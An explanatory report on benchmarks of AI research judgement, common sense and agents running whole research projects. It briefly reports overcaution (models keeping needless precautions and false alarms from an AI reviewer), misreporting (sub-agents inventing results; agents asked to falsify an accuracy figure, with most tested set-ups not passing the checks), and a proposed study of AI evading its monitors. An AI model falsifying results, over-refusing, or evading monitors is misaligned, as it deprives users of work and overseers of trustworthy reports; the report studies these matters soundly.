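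Benchmark designers have no answer key for which research is worth doing, so they have tried three substitutes. Some ask experienced researchers which proposal they prefer, but researchers often disagree and may all favour what is fashionable in their field. Others count how often later papers cite the work, but citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on how well known the authors are. Others look at what happened when somebody tried the idea. This is closest to what a laboratory wants to know, but somebody has to test each idea, and a good idea can fail because it was carried out badly.

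### Agreement with safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models share the preferences of people who work on AI safety. Much of their work has no metric to maximise, because it involves forecasting what future systems might do. If AI speeds up the rest of AI research, safety researchers may have to automate their own work to keep pace, including the parts that no program can score.

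Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 read 93 project ideas that professional researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, and worked out what questions might have prompted them. It then wrote new proposals to answer such questions. One would measure whether an AI system gets better at evading its monitors when it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays. After several rounds of filtering, Baig and colleagues had 135 proposals for 45 questions.

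Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence. Four people assessed the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, with about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about four more and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each person's preferences against those of the two people in the other pair:

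| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

These researchers' first impressions agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not help, and confidence alone helped little, if at all. Agreement rose clearly above chance only where researchers had discussed a proposal and still felt sure. It reached 68% in those cases, but there were just 65 such comparisons.

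Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one person had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily fix. In another 23%, the two people had different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Ten minutes of reading and talking is unlikely to settle these last two kinds of disagreement.

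For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident in both scores after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. They used no proposal in more than ten pairs, which left 92 pairs built from 50 proposals. To estimate how well people would do, they took a score for each proposal from somebody who had not discussed it with the original researcher. The proposal with the higher score matched the original preference 77% of the time. This figure therefore measures agreement among people who had discussed the proposals with others, on pairs that a colleague found clear.

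Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none of their scores differed clearly from guessing. These models included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Baig and colleagues describe as at the frontier on general agentic benchmarks.

### What 92 pairs can show

On 92 pairs, a model whose preferences were unrelated to the researchers' would usually score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average, the same as Fable 5's score. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time. But these tests reuse the same pairs, so they don't independently confirm the result.

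The evidence for a gap between models and people is stronger. A model that really agreed with the researchers 77% of the time would very rarely score as low as 60%, though the human figure of 77% is an estimate from 85 pairs. TASTE is much too small to rank the models or detect gradual progress. Telling a model with a true accuracy of 55% from one that guesses would take nearly 800 independent pairs.

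Only a score of about 40% or lower would be unlikely to result from bad luck, so even the lowest results are weak evidence that a model judges research worse than random guessing would. But if skill at agentic tasks also gave models this kind of judgement, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol should have scored well above chance, and they did not.

Part of the models' trouble is that they give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% describe the same set-up, it got only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question right. The instructions, which the models also read, asked researchers not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question. Judging by their written justifications, the models still based 42% of their predictions on this when the two proposals shared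 a question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Developers train models to do what a prompt asks, which is useful elsewhere, but a researcher sometimes has to notice that the best project answers a different question.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models. The people could argue with a colleague, while each model answered alone. Opus 4.6 had also written the proposals and helped to filter them, so it had already removed the ones it could recognise as weak. The remaining differences between proposals may be hard for related models to detect.

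Even a perfect score would show only that a model agrees with ten researchers, recruited through one fellowship and one research centre. Nobody has carried out the 50 projects, so the researchers' judgments can't be checked against results. A laboratory could still use a model that reliably predicted its senior researchers' opinions to get feedback on a thousand ideas in an afternoon. But the model would also reproduce any mistakes those researchers shared.

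### Counting citations

Citations provide far more data than a panel of ten people. *TastyBench*, which Parv Mahajan and two colleagues published in December 2025, ranks 38 papers from early 2024 by how fast they gathered citations over their first 15 months. All the papers propose ways to train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each read short summaries of the core ideas and compared them in pairs. All three predicted the ranking poorly. When Gemini could read each paper's full introduction and methods, its ranking correlated with the citation ranking at about 0.53, but those sections often reveal how the work turned out.

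Mahajan and colleagues concluded that the models lacked superhuman taste, but suspected that citations were a flawed measure of it. They had no human results for comparison, so the models may have been no worse than people at an almost impossible task.

A later benchmark, *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), combines citations with other measures. Models score 300 published papers from physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. The right answer for each paper is a weighted average of seven components, on a scale from 0 to 100. Citations have the largest weight, at 29.5%, while the journal's prestige has 15.3% and the number of authors and countries involved has 10.1%. The other components include estimates of how unusual the paper's combination of topics is and how far it broke with earlier work.

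One of the 300 is a 1998 paper on cooling trapped atoms, with an index of 46.4. It scores 79 for breaking with earlier work but only 14 for its team. If a large international team had published the same paper and scored 100 for that component, the index would have been 0.101 × (100 − 14), or almost 9 points, higher. The other weights also favour popularity, because Gao and colleagues set them according to how well each component predicts citations and journal prestige.

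Most of the ten models did better when they could query databases of publications. This improvement is only weak evidence of research taste, because the same databases supplied the data for the index. The papers date from 1996 to 2023, so the models' training data may also have included information about the papers' reputations.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, reject citations as a measure of research quality. They cite earlier studies which found that citations reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories, the prestige of journals and the effects of networks more than quality. Citations also take time to accumulate, and by then a new model's training data may include information about the paper's success.

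These problems become more serious when developers train on citations rather than only test with them. *AI can learn scientific taste* (Jingqi Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses citation counts, and the scientific literature could supply an enormous number of training examples. But a model rewarded for picking the more cited of two papers can succeed by learning which topics are fashionable. Comparing only papers from the same field and year would remove the crudest shortcuts, but the model could still learn what famous laboratories tend to work on. To show that it had learned to judge quality, its developers would need to test it on work whose quality and popularity don't match. Évariste Galois's work on equations would make a good test case, since it went almost unnoticed for some twenty years.

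*IdeaTaste* avoids the wait for citations by giving models the literature as it stood in 2025, asking them to propose research, and measuring how closely the proposals match what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models fell well short of the human communities, both in the papers they cited and in the ideas themselves. The comparison is informative as a test of forecasting where a field is going, but as a measure of taste it would give a low score to an excellent idea that nobody else had.

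### Choosing the next step in a real project

Trehan and Chopra ask a model to choose the next step for an existing project instead of judging a proposal on its own. Each of their 80 questions summarises the goal and main results of a recent machine-learning paper and offers two directions for further work, one recommended by the paper's authors and one taken from a similar paper. In one example, a team had trained an AI agent to search biomedical papers. The team recommended giving the agent tools that scientists use, such as a way to follow citations from paper to paper. The other option was to let human experts approve and redirect the agent's decisions.

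Many models tend to pick whichever option comes first, so Trehan and Chopra asked each question twice, in both orders. They counted a match only if the model picked the authors' direction both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The eight models, which included Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, scored between 45.0% and 67.5%. In a pilot with ten people, who saw each question in only one order, 61% of the choices matched the authors'.

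When models disagreed with the authors, they often did so consistently, and several models often made the same choice. On 24 of the 80 questions, at least four of the eight models chose the other direction both times. They often preferred to scale a method up or extend it to new settings when the authors had recommended improving the method or applying it. Trehan and Chopra rightly do not call these choices mistakes. Authors may write the suggestions at the end of a paper out of politeness to reviewers, and a team with a promising next idea has a reason to keep it quiet.

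*The Tasteful Agent*, by Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), cites *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2025), as evidence that judgements of research ideas often reverse once somebody carries them out. Pan and colleagues therefore take the correct answers for their own benchmark from recorded outcomes.

Pan and colleagues use records of AI agents, which often attempt the same task many times. Two attempts may proceed the same way up to some point and then diverge, with one succeeding and the other failing. Pan and colleagues cut the record at that point, describe the two directions in neutral words and ask a model which is better. They also use single attempts in which an agent took one direction, ran into an error and finished the task by another route. They kept 502 of 4,657 candidate questions, after removing those that several models could answer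 from the wording alone and those whose outcome did not clearly support one side. Of the 502 questions, 390 come from programming tasks and 112 from small AI research tasks.

Pan and colleagues also require a correct answer in both orders, so guessing again scores 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. Scores depended heavily on when the deciding evidence appeared. Models averaged 62.3% when a fact already in the record ruled out one direction, but 21.0%, no better than guessing, when it took substantial further work to find out which direction was better. Letting two of the models reason for longer made almost no difference. Some of the hardest questions may be unanswerable at the moment of choice, even for a person. If so, a low score on them doesn't indicate poor judgement.

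Pan and colleagues compared 11 of the models' results with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the SWE-bench programming test. The correlation was 0.63, so models that program better also tend to choose better research directions. On the programming questions, where the link should be closest, the correlation was only 0.37. The four models with the highest SWE-bench Verified scores were within 4 points of one another on that test but almost 11 points apart in choosing directions. With so few models, neither correlation is precise, but the results don't suggest that a coding score can stand in for a measure of this kind of judgement.

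Models can be trained to make this kind of judgement, at least in programming. Pan and colleagues showed a small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, the better direction for each question and recorded its reasoning. They then trained a second copy to produce the same reasoning without seeing the answer. On questions from tasks not used in training, the copy scored 47.9%, up from 30.0%. When it advised an agent on 41 new tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. Advice that was always correct would have raised it to 39.0%.

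That is a large effect, but earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks had already shown the adviser where the important choices lay and what the two options were. Somebody starting a new project doesn't have this information, and much of a good researcher's skill may be in noticing that there is a choice to make.

### When the model second-guesses the researcher

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares next steps proposed by AI models with those taken by the company's own researchers. Anthropic searched sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Anthropic then gave various models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could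 see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%. Anthropic says this was not a like-for-like contest, because it had picked moments when the researcher's choice was known to leave room for improvement. Even with that advantage, the best model of late 2025 did better than the researcher only about half the time, which is unimpressive.

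Anthropic also tested 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong move, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in five of a researcher's decisions is a detour and the rest are strong. A model that wins 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong decisions would win about 29% of all decisions (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%). A team would then do worse by always following the model than by following the researcher, but it might gain a good deal by asking the model for a second opinion whenever work seemed to be going badly.

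The judge's ratings are also uncertain, because it had information about how the researcher's path ended but not about where the model's would have led, and an untested suggestion is easy to overrate. The judge also belonged to the same family as the models it was judging. These problems matter less for the trend from 51% to 64%, because they affected both models, and Anthropic treats the trend as an early sign that judgement is improving. But the same article says that large gaps remain in how well Claude chooses goals, and that people are still better at deciding which problems matter.

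### Why the results differ so much

The headline scores of 60% for TASTE and 59.7% for *The Tasteful Agent* aren't directly comparable, because guessing scores 50% on one and 25% on the other. A simple way to compare them is to assume that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. If *s* is its score and *g* is the score from guessing, then *k* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

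| Test | What counts as right | Best model's score | Best model's *k* | People's *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | A confident researcher's preference | 60% | 20% | 54% |
| *The Tasteful Agent* | The direction that worked | 59.7% | 46% | Not reported here |
| Trehan and Chopra | The authors' own recommendation | 67.5% | 57% | 22% |

The comparison is rough, and the 22% comes from a small pilot that covered only some of the questions. But the highest figure for models comes from the test that used the oldest models, so the models' general ability can't explain the differences.

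A better explanation is that the questions differ in how much of the answer they contain. In 80% of Trehan and Chopra's pairs, the authors' direction resembles the project description more closely than the alternative does, so a reader can often answer correctly by choosing the closer match. In Pan and colleagues' questions, the record sometimes contains the deciding fact, and models do well when it does. A TASTE pair contains no such clue. The researcher's preference depends on which techniques they have learned tend to disappoint and on what they think the field needs.

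The choices also differ in size. An agent that picks a direction within a programming task is making a tactical decision, and it may learn within the hour whether it was right. Developers can collect thousands of such outcomes and train on them, as Pan and colleagues did on a small scale. Choosing between two safety projects is a strategic decision that yields little feedback, which may be why the human experts agreed so poorly until they had talked to each other.

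AI agents could make it easier to collect outcomes for short projects. If a project costs a few hundred dollars, a laboratory can run two competing proposals and see whether a human or an AI judge would have chosen better. This would work for a question such as which data filter lowers a model's loss, but not for many safety questions, because people may still disagree after a project is finished about whether it made any future system safer.

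## Do AI systems still lack everyday common sense, and does research suffer from it?

Choosing between research projects takes years of training, but researchers also rely on ordinary common sense, which AI researchers have been trying to give machines since the 1950s.

### Tests of common sense since 1959

In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, published "Programs with Common Sense", which proposed a program that would draw the obvious conclusions from whatever people told it. In the main example, someone is at a desk at home, their car is also at home, and they want to get to the airport. Given a few facts, such as that people can walk around a home and drive around a county, the program should conclude that the person must walk to the car and then drive. But somebody had to write all these facts down, and in 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described part of this difficulty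 as the frame problem. Driving a car changes its location but not its colour or owner, and a program needs some way to infer this without a list of everything that stays the same.

In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made of questions called Winograd schemas. In one, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the reader has to say what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle the answer, so a program apparently has to know something about trophies and suitcases. But by 2019 language models were answering more than 90% of such questions correctly.

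Multiple-choice tests soon followed. HellaSwag asks how an everyday scene is most likely to continue. In 2019, people scored about 95% on it and the best models scored less than 50%. GPT-4 scored 95% in 2023. In USC Viterbi's *New Test Reveals AI Still Lacks Common Sense* (2020), the computer scientist Xiang Ren complained that such tests give a machine only four or five answers to choose from. One question asks whether adults use glue sticks in a classroom, an office or a desk drawer, and a model could pick "office" just because that word often occurs with others in the question.

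SimpleBench is a newer test, written to be hard even for models that reason well. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 questions with six options each, and every model answers them five times. One public example describes someone putting ice cubes into a hot frying pan minute by minute, and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The question looks like arithmetic, but the answer is none because the ice melts.

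When SimpleBench launched, the best model, o1-preview, scored 41.7%. By November 2025, the benchmark listed Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6% as of September 8, 2026. The human baseline is 83.7%, but it comes from only 225 answers (nine people answering 25 questions each), so chance alone could move it by about five points in either direction. The best models are therefore about level with people on this test. They also get a useful hint, since the standard prompt includes the instruction to "always pick the most realistic answer".

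Other recent results agree, at least for text. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that players must work out without instructions. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that the model scored 80% on everyday tasks such as shopping and meal planning, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

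Pictures and video are still much harder for models. Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test from October 2026, has 522 questions such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones. People scored 93.1%, compared with 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 44.6% for Opus 5.5, according to the Russian news report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). About 94% of the errors came from missing something visible, and 5% from faulty reasoning. Missing visible details could be a serious handicap at a laboratory bench, but less of one in AI research, which mostly involves text, code and numbers.

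### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, even though the user had said the purpose was to wash the car, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026).

A person who answers correctly takes several unstated facts for granted. The car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned, it is presumably at home now, and somebody has to drive it there. A model that fails usually treats the question as one about how a person should travel 50 metres, and compares time, fuel and exercise. That reasoning would be sound for an errand that didn't require the car, such as buying a coffee.

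In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times through Opper, a company that provides access to many models. Five models were right every time and 33 were never right. The five included Opus 4.6 but also Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and much older model, while GPT-5.2 failed all ten times, so skill at harder reasoning evidently did not decide the outcome. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% correctly chose to drive, so more than a quarter made the same mistake as the models.

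These models date from February or earlier, and the newest ones may not fail in the same way. But the old failures are still useful for working out what goes wrong. Many of the models probably knew that the car must be at the car wash, even when they answered wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly in four runs out of ten, and gave this as its reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic car wash might require the car, then recommended walking anyway.

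Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, found better evidence that the distance gets too much weight. They took seven models whose internal probabilities are public and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance they calculated

*s* = ln *p*(walk) − ln *p*(drive)

A positive *s* means the model prefers walking. If a model fully accounted for the fact that the car has to be there, *s* would stay negative at every distance. Instead, *s* started lower than it did for a trip to a coffee shop but fell with distance in much the same way. The six models that failed switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

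The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, chose to drive at every distance, but its curve had the same shape. For a coffee shop 10 metres away its *s* was 0.9, or about a 71% preference for walking. The need for the car lowered *s* by about 2.5 on average, to roughly −1.6, or 17%. The model got the question right because its initial preference for walking was weak. All seven models weighed the need for the car against the distance, when that need alone should have decided the answer.

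A correct answer can therefore be misleading, so Li and colleagues built a test of 100 paired questions. The two versions of each question differ by a word or so, as in Winograd schemas. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry, so the more convenient option becomes the right one. A model that always picks the cautious option would get every first version right and every second version wrong.

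| Who answered | Cautious choice when needed | Cautious choice when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the questions. Even so, most of the ten models tested in July 2026 were clearly worse than people at dropping a precaution when it no longer applied. The models also still had trouble with questions in which something had to be physically present. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. This suggests that the original failure was not specific to the wording of one sentence.

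The prompt still matters a great deal. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when a short prompt made it reason in a set order, but in at most 30% of trials when the same instructions were part of a long commercial prompt.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, collected 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that encourage a calculation. The best of 12 models, Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases. Models did worse on requests with more numbers. Sometimes a model mentioned the problem but went ahead anyway. When Wu and colleagues asked four models about those cases again without the original task, they answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

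Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. Their experiment shows this only for answers that had already mentioned the problem. In another 31% of cases, Opus 4.7 never mentioned it, and nobody tested whether it had the relevant knowledge. They also kept only requests that a strong model had failed, so 54.8% is not an estimate of how often models show common sense in everyday use.

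### What a research intern would notice

AARRI-Bench applies the same idea to research. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, asked a group ranging from undergraduate interns to senior doctoral students to write tasks based on their own frustrations with AI agents. They were to choose tasks that a person would find easy but an agent would probably fail. The 82 tasks cover four areas: judging work against what is normal in the field, thinking independently, dealing with people and tools, and technical work. Each task gives the agent a folder of papers, data, code or messages, and a program checks what the agent writes. A task counts as solved only if the agent's work passes every check.

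Opus 4.7 got the best score, 68.3% (56 of the 82 tasks), with a simple harness, the software that lets a model use tools. It scored 64.6% and 62.2% with two more elaborate harnesses. Each agent attempted each task once, so such small differences could easily be luck.

In one task, the agent reviews a paper whose accompanying data is fabricated. All the results end in the same digit. If last digits were random, the chance of 20 numbers all sharing one would be about 1 in 10¹⁹. Nearly every agent missed this and criticised smaller flaws. Opus 4.7 noticed it with one harness but not with the other two, so it could evidently detect the pattern but did not reliably check for it.

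In a task about exploring new research directions, Opus 4.7 twice proposed a slightly reworded version of an idea that had already been turned down. In another task, a supervisor asks the agent to change an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.85 because the hypothesis predicts the higher number. Only 8 of 20 combinations of model and harness passed all the checks, although four of the 20 used older models. The other 12 did not necessarily falsify the result, because the checks look for particular patterns in the text and could miss a refusal that is worded differently.

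The overall score is a poor measure of common sense, partly because some tasks require training, for example to know that a *p*-value of 0.031 is weak evidence when it is the best of 12 experiments. The best agent also did worst on technical work (8 of 14 tasks solved) and better on independent thinking (10 of 13). Wang and colleagues report no human score, so the claim that people find these tasks straightforward rests on the judgement of those who wrote the tasks.

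### Do these lapses matter for research?

Wunderlich argues that models that cannot reliably take one obvious step should not be trusted with long chains of them. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its decisions, it has only about a 37% chance of finishing a project of 100 independent decisions without a serious mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰).

This estimate is too pessimistic because real mistakes tend to cluster. The best agent on AARRI-Bench passed 89.7% of the individual checks, and there were about six per task. If its failures had been independent, it would have solved about 52% of the tasks (0.897⁶), but it solved 68%. Still, one oversight can spoil a job that an agent has mostly done well. When agents failed a task, they had on average passed more than half of its checks.

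One reply is that questions written to fool models are weak evidence about ordinary work. People get the car-wash question wrong too, and many of them are presumably competent at their jobs. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes two camps, only one of which takes the failures as proof that AI is not very intelligent. AI systems can also do good research despite careless habits. In TasteVal, Fable 5.1 beat the experts on average although it rarely checked whether results were due to luck.

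Checks can also make up for many lapses. In the example of 100 decisions, a check that caught nine in ten mistakes would raise the chance that a project ends up free of mistakes from 37% to about 90%. METR caught the lucky runs in the NanoGPT speedrun by rerunning the programs, and Lean catches invalid steps in proofs.

But somebody has to know what to check for. A program trained on invented data will run without an error message, and repeating the analysis will give the same answer. Better models may make such mistakes harder to find. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models in a test of long office projects missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details scattered across several documents. Fable 5 met every requirement in only 3% of the tasks.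 This supports the view that nobody should leave such a system alone with data it has no other way to verify. It is a much weaker objection to automating work where a rerun or a proof checker exposes the mistake.

A laboratory could have a second AI system look for anything odd, but it may miss the same problems as the first. Wu and colleagues found that the weaker models in their test tended to fail on the same requests. A reviewing system can also flag problems that don't exist. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers and told it which hidden requirement each question was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on versions of the questions where that requirement no longer applied. Without that information, it made no mistakes.

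False alarms create a lot of extra work when real problems are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 datasets are faulty, and a reviewer flags all ten but also 18% of the sound ones, the rate at which Opus 4.6 was needlessly cautious in the paired questions. The reviewer would raise 188 alarms, of which about one in 19 would be real, and somebody would still need the common sense to tell which ones were real.

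## How do AI agents fare when they run whole research projects?

Over a long project, an agent's mistakes can build up, but the agent also has time to notice and correct them. Tests of single decisions can't show which of these happens. Several research teams have therefore given agents whole projects, from a question to a finished paper or a working method.

### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers the agents could not look up. They took the main questions from two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

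The Personas project was about whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The agent had to produce a method, show whether the traits can be combined, and test whether they affect a behaviour the agent had not trained for. The other project was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the old data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the data change in harmless ways. The alarm had to work without the right answers for the new data.

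Both agents used Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, software that lets a model use tools and delegate jobs to copies of itself. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, extra money for processors, and full web access. Each could check its remaining time and money at any time. It could also get its drafts reviewed by three outside AI tools and by a copy of itself that saw only the draft. People stepped in once to work around a software bug, once to extend the deadline from five days to six, and once to ask for a more readable draft.

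The Personas paper got a 2 ("reject") on a scale from 1 to 6, and the TabPFN paper got a 1 ("strong reject"). Both reviewers were confident in their scores.

But the agents did all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing folder, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions before the runs, and 9 of the 11 who answered this question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but no agent did. The reviewers were also impressed by the agents' literature searches and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones they themselves had started with.

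### What went wrong

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and identified five kinds of failure. Some of these failures involve scientific judgement, and others only ordinary judgement.

The agents misjudged how much evidence a claim needs. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none made a good alarm, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent had also tested its ideas mostly on data it had altered artificially. The alarm it finally recommended uses only the model's predictions, and scored 0.76 on such data but 0.60 on data that had changed in real life. The score is the chance that the alarm ranks a harmful change above a harmless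 one, so guessing would get 0.5. In the Personas project, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and measured the effect mainly by counting words typical of that trait. The count could rise even if little else about the model's personality had changed. It takes scientific training to see why these tests are weak.

Criticism did not lead to better experiments. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and each round ended in a "weak reject". The AI reviews contained many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight. It mostly added caveats and narrowed its claims when it needed to run a stronger experiment. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."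 This is again a failure of scientific judgement, because the agent needed to work out which objection was fatal and what experiment would answer it.

The agents also failed to start again when their approach was not working. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a seventh it wrote a paper arguing that such an alarm has no advantage over simpler ones. It could have handed the problem to a fresh copy of itself that knew nothing about the failed attempts. The test's rules partly explain this, since each agent had to submit a paper and could not just report that it had failed. Abandoning a bad plan takes some common sense in any job, but an agent also needs a scientist's judgement to recognise that six quick failures are weak evidence about whether a seventh idea would work.

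Managing time and money needs no scientific training, but the agents did it badly. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It spent just over a third of its budget for running the model, and the TabPFN agent spent about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn how long work takes from human writing and so underestimate how much an agent can do in an hour.

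The fifth failure was that the agents stopped following instructions as the days went by. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review. Each agent had one paid credit for the best AI reviewing tool, but only one used its credit. The agents acknowledged the rules about exploration time early on, then ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues think that the instructions got lost when the software condensed the record of earlier work to fit the model's limited memory. The failure to follow instructions was a lapse in ordinary judgement, much like those in AARRI-Bench.

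The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, so better time management and shorter papers would not have been enough to get these papers accepted. But the lapses in time management and length probably made the scientific ones worse. An agent that stops exploring after five hours tests its ideas less thoroughly than one that uses the 42 hours it planned.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left to test the best one properly. It found and used a real dataset that had changed over time, a clear improvement, but again its experiments were too small and it contributed nothing new.

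Dishonesty was not among the agents' problems. They started with exciting claims but dropped them when the results did not hold up. In five cases, a copy of the agent doing part of the work invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it every time.

### How much two rejections can show

The collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would get at least a weak accept. Two rejections are weak evidence against that estimate, because if agents succeeded in 30% of such projects, both papers would still fail 49% of the time (0.7²). A 30% success rate would look unlikely by the usual 5% standard only after nine failures in a row. The logs are better evidence than the scores, since the same mistakes appeared in both projects, in the repeat with another model and in two earlier pilot runs.

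The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had spent months answering the same question in a different way. Either fact could have made them harsher. The AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms, which suggests that the problems were real. But they rejected every draft they saw from the agents' own reviewing set-up, so it is unclear whether they would have recognised a good paper.

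There was also no comparison with a human researcher given the same question, budget and six days. The original papers took much longer to produce and used far more processor time. A person might have failed to write an acceptable paper too, but probably wouldn't have left most of the budget unspent.

The software around the model may have held the agents back. The OpenClaw bug forced the TabPFN agent to restart 14 times and the Personas agent five times, and each time the agent lost some of its working memory. But the two runs failed in similar ways, and so did the run with Codex. After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Anthropic's Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw set-up. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of the changes solved the main problems. The team could not use Fable 5 as the researcher because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier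 AI research.

Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about what the agents lacked. Some blame a lack of creativity, others poor reasoning, and others "epistemic lock-in", which means sticking to a conclusion once reached. If the agents were locked in, software that regularly hands the problem to a fresh copy of the agent might help a good deal, but if they couldn't think of a better experiment, the fresh copy would get stuck in the same place. We can't tell from the logs which explanation is right, because the agents rarely tried starting afresh.

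Several members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They say so in the paper, and they published the reviews and the agents' work so that others can check their interpretation.

### Projects with a score to improve

Agents have done far better on problems where a program can measure success. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of agents that studied how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Safety researchers care about this problem because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

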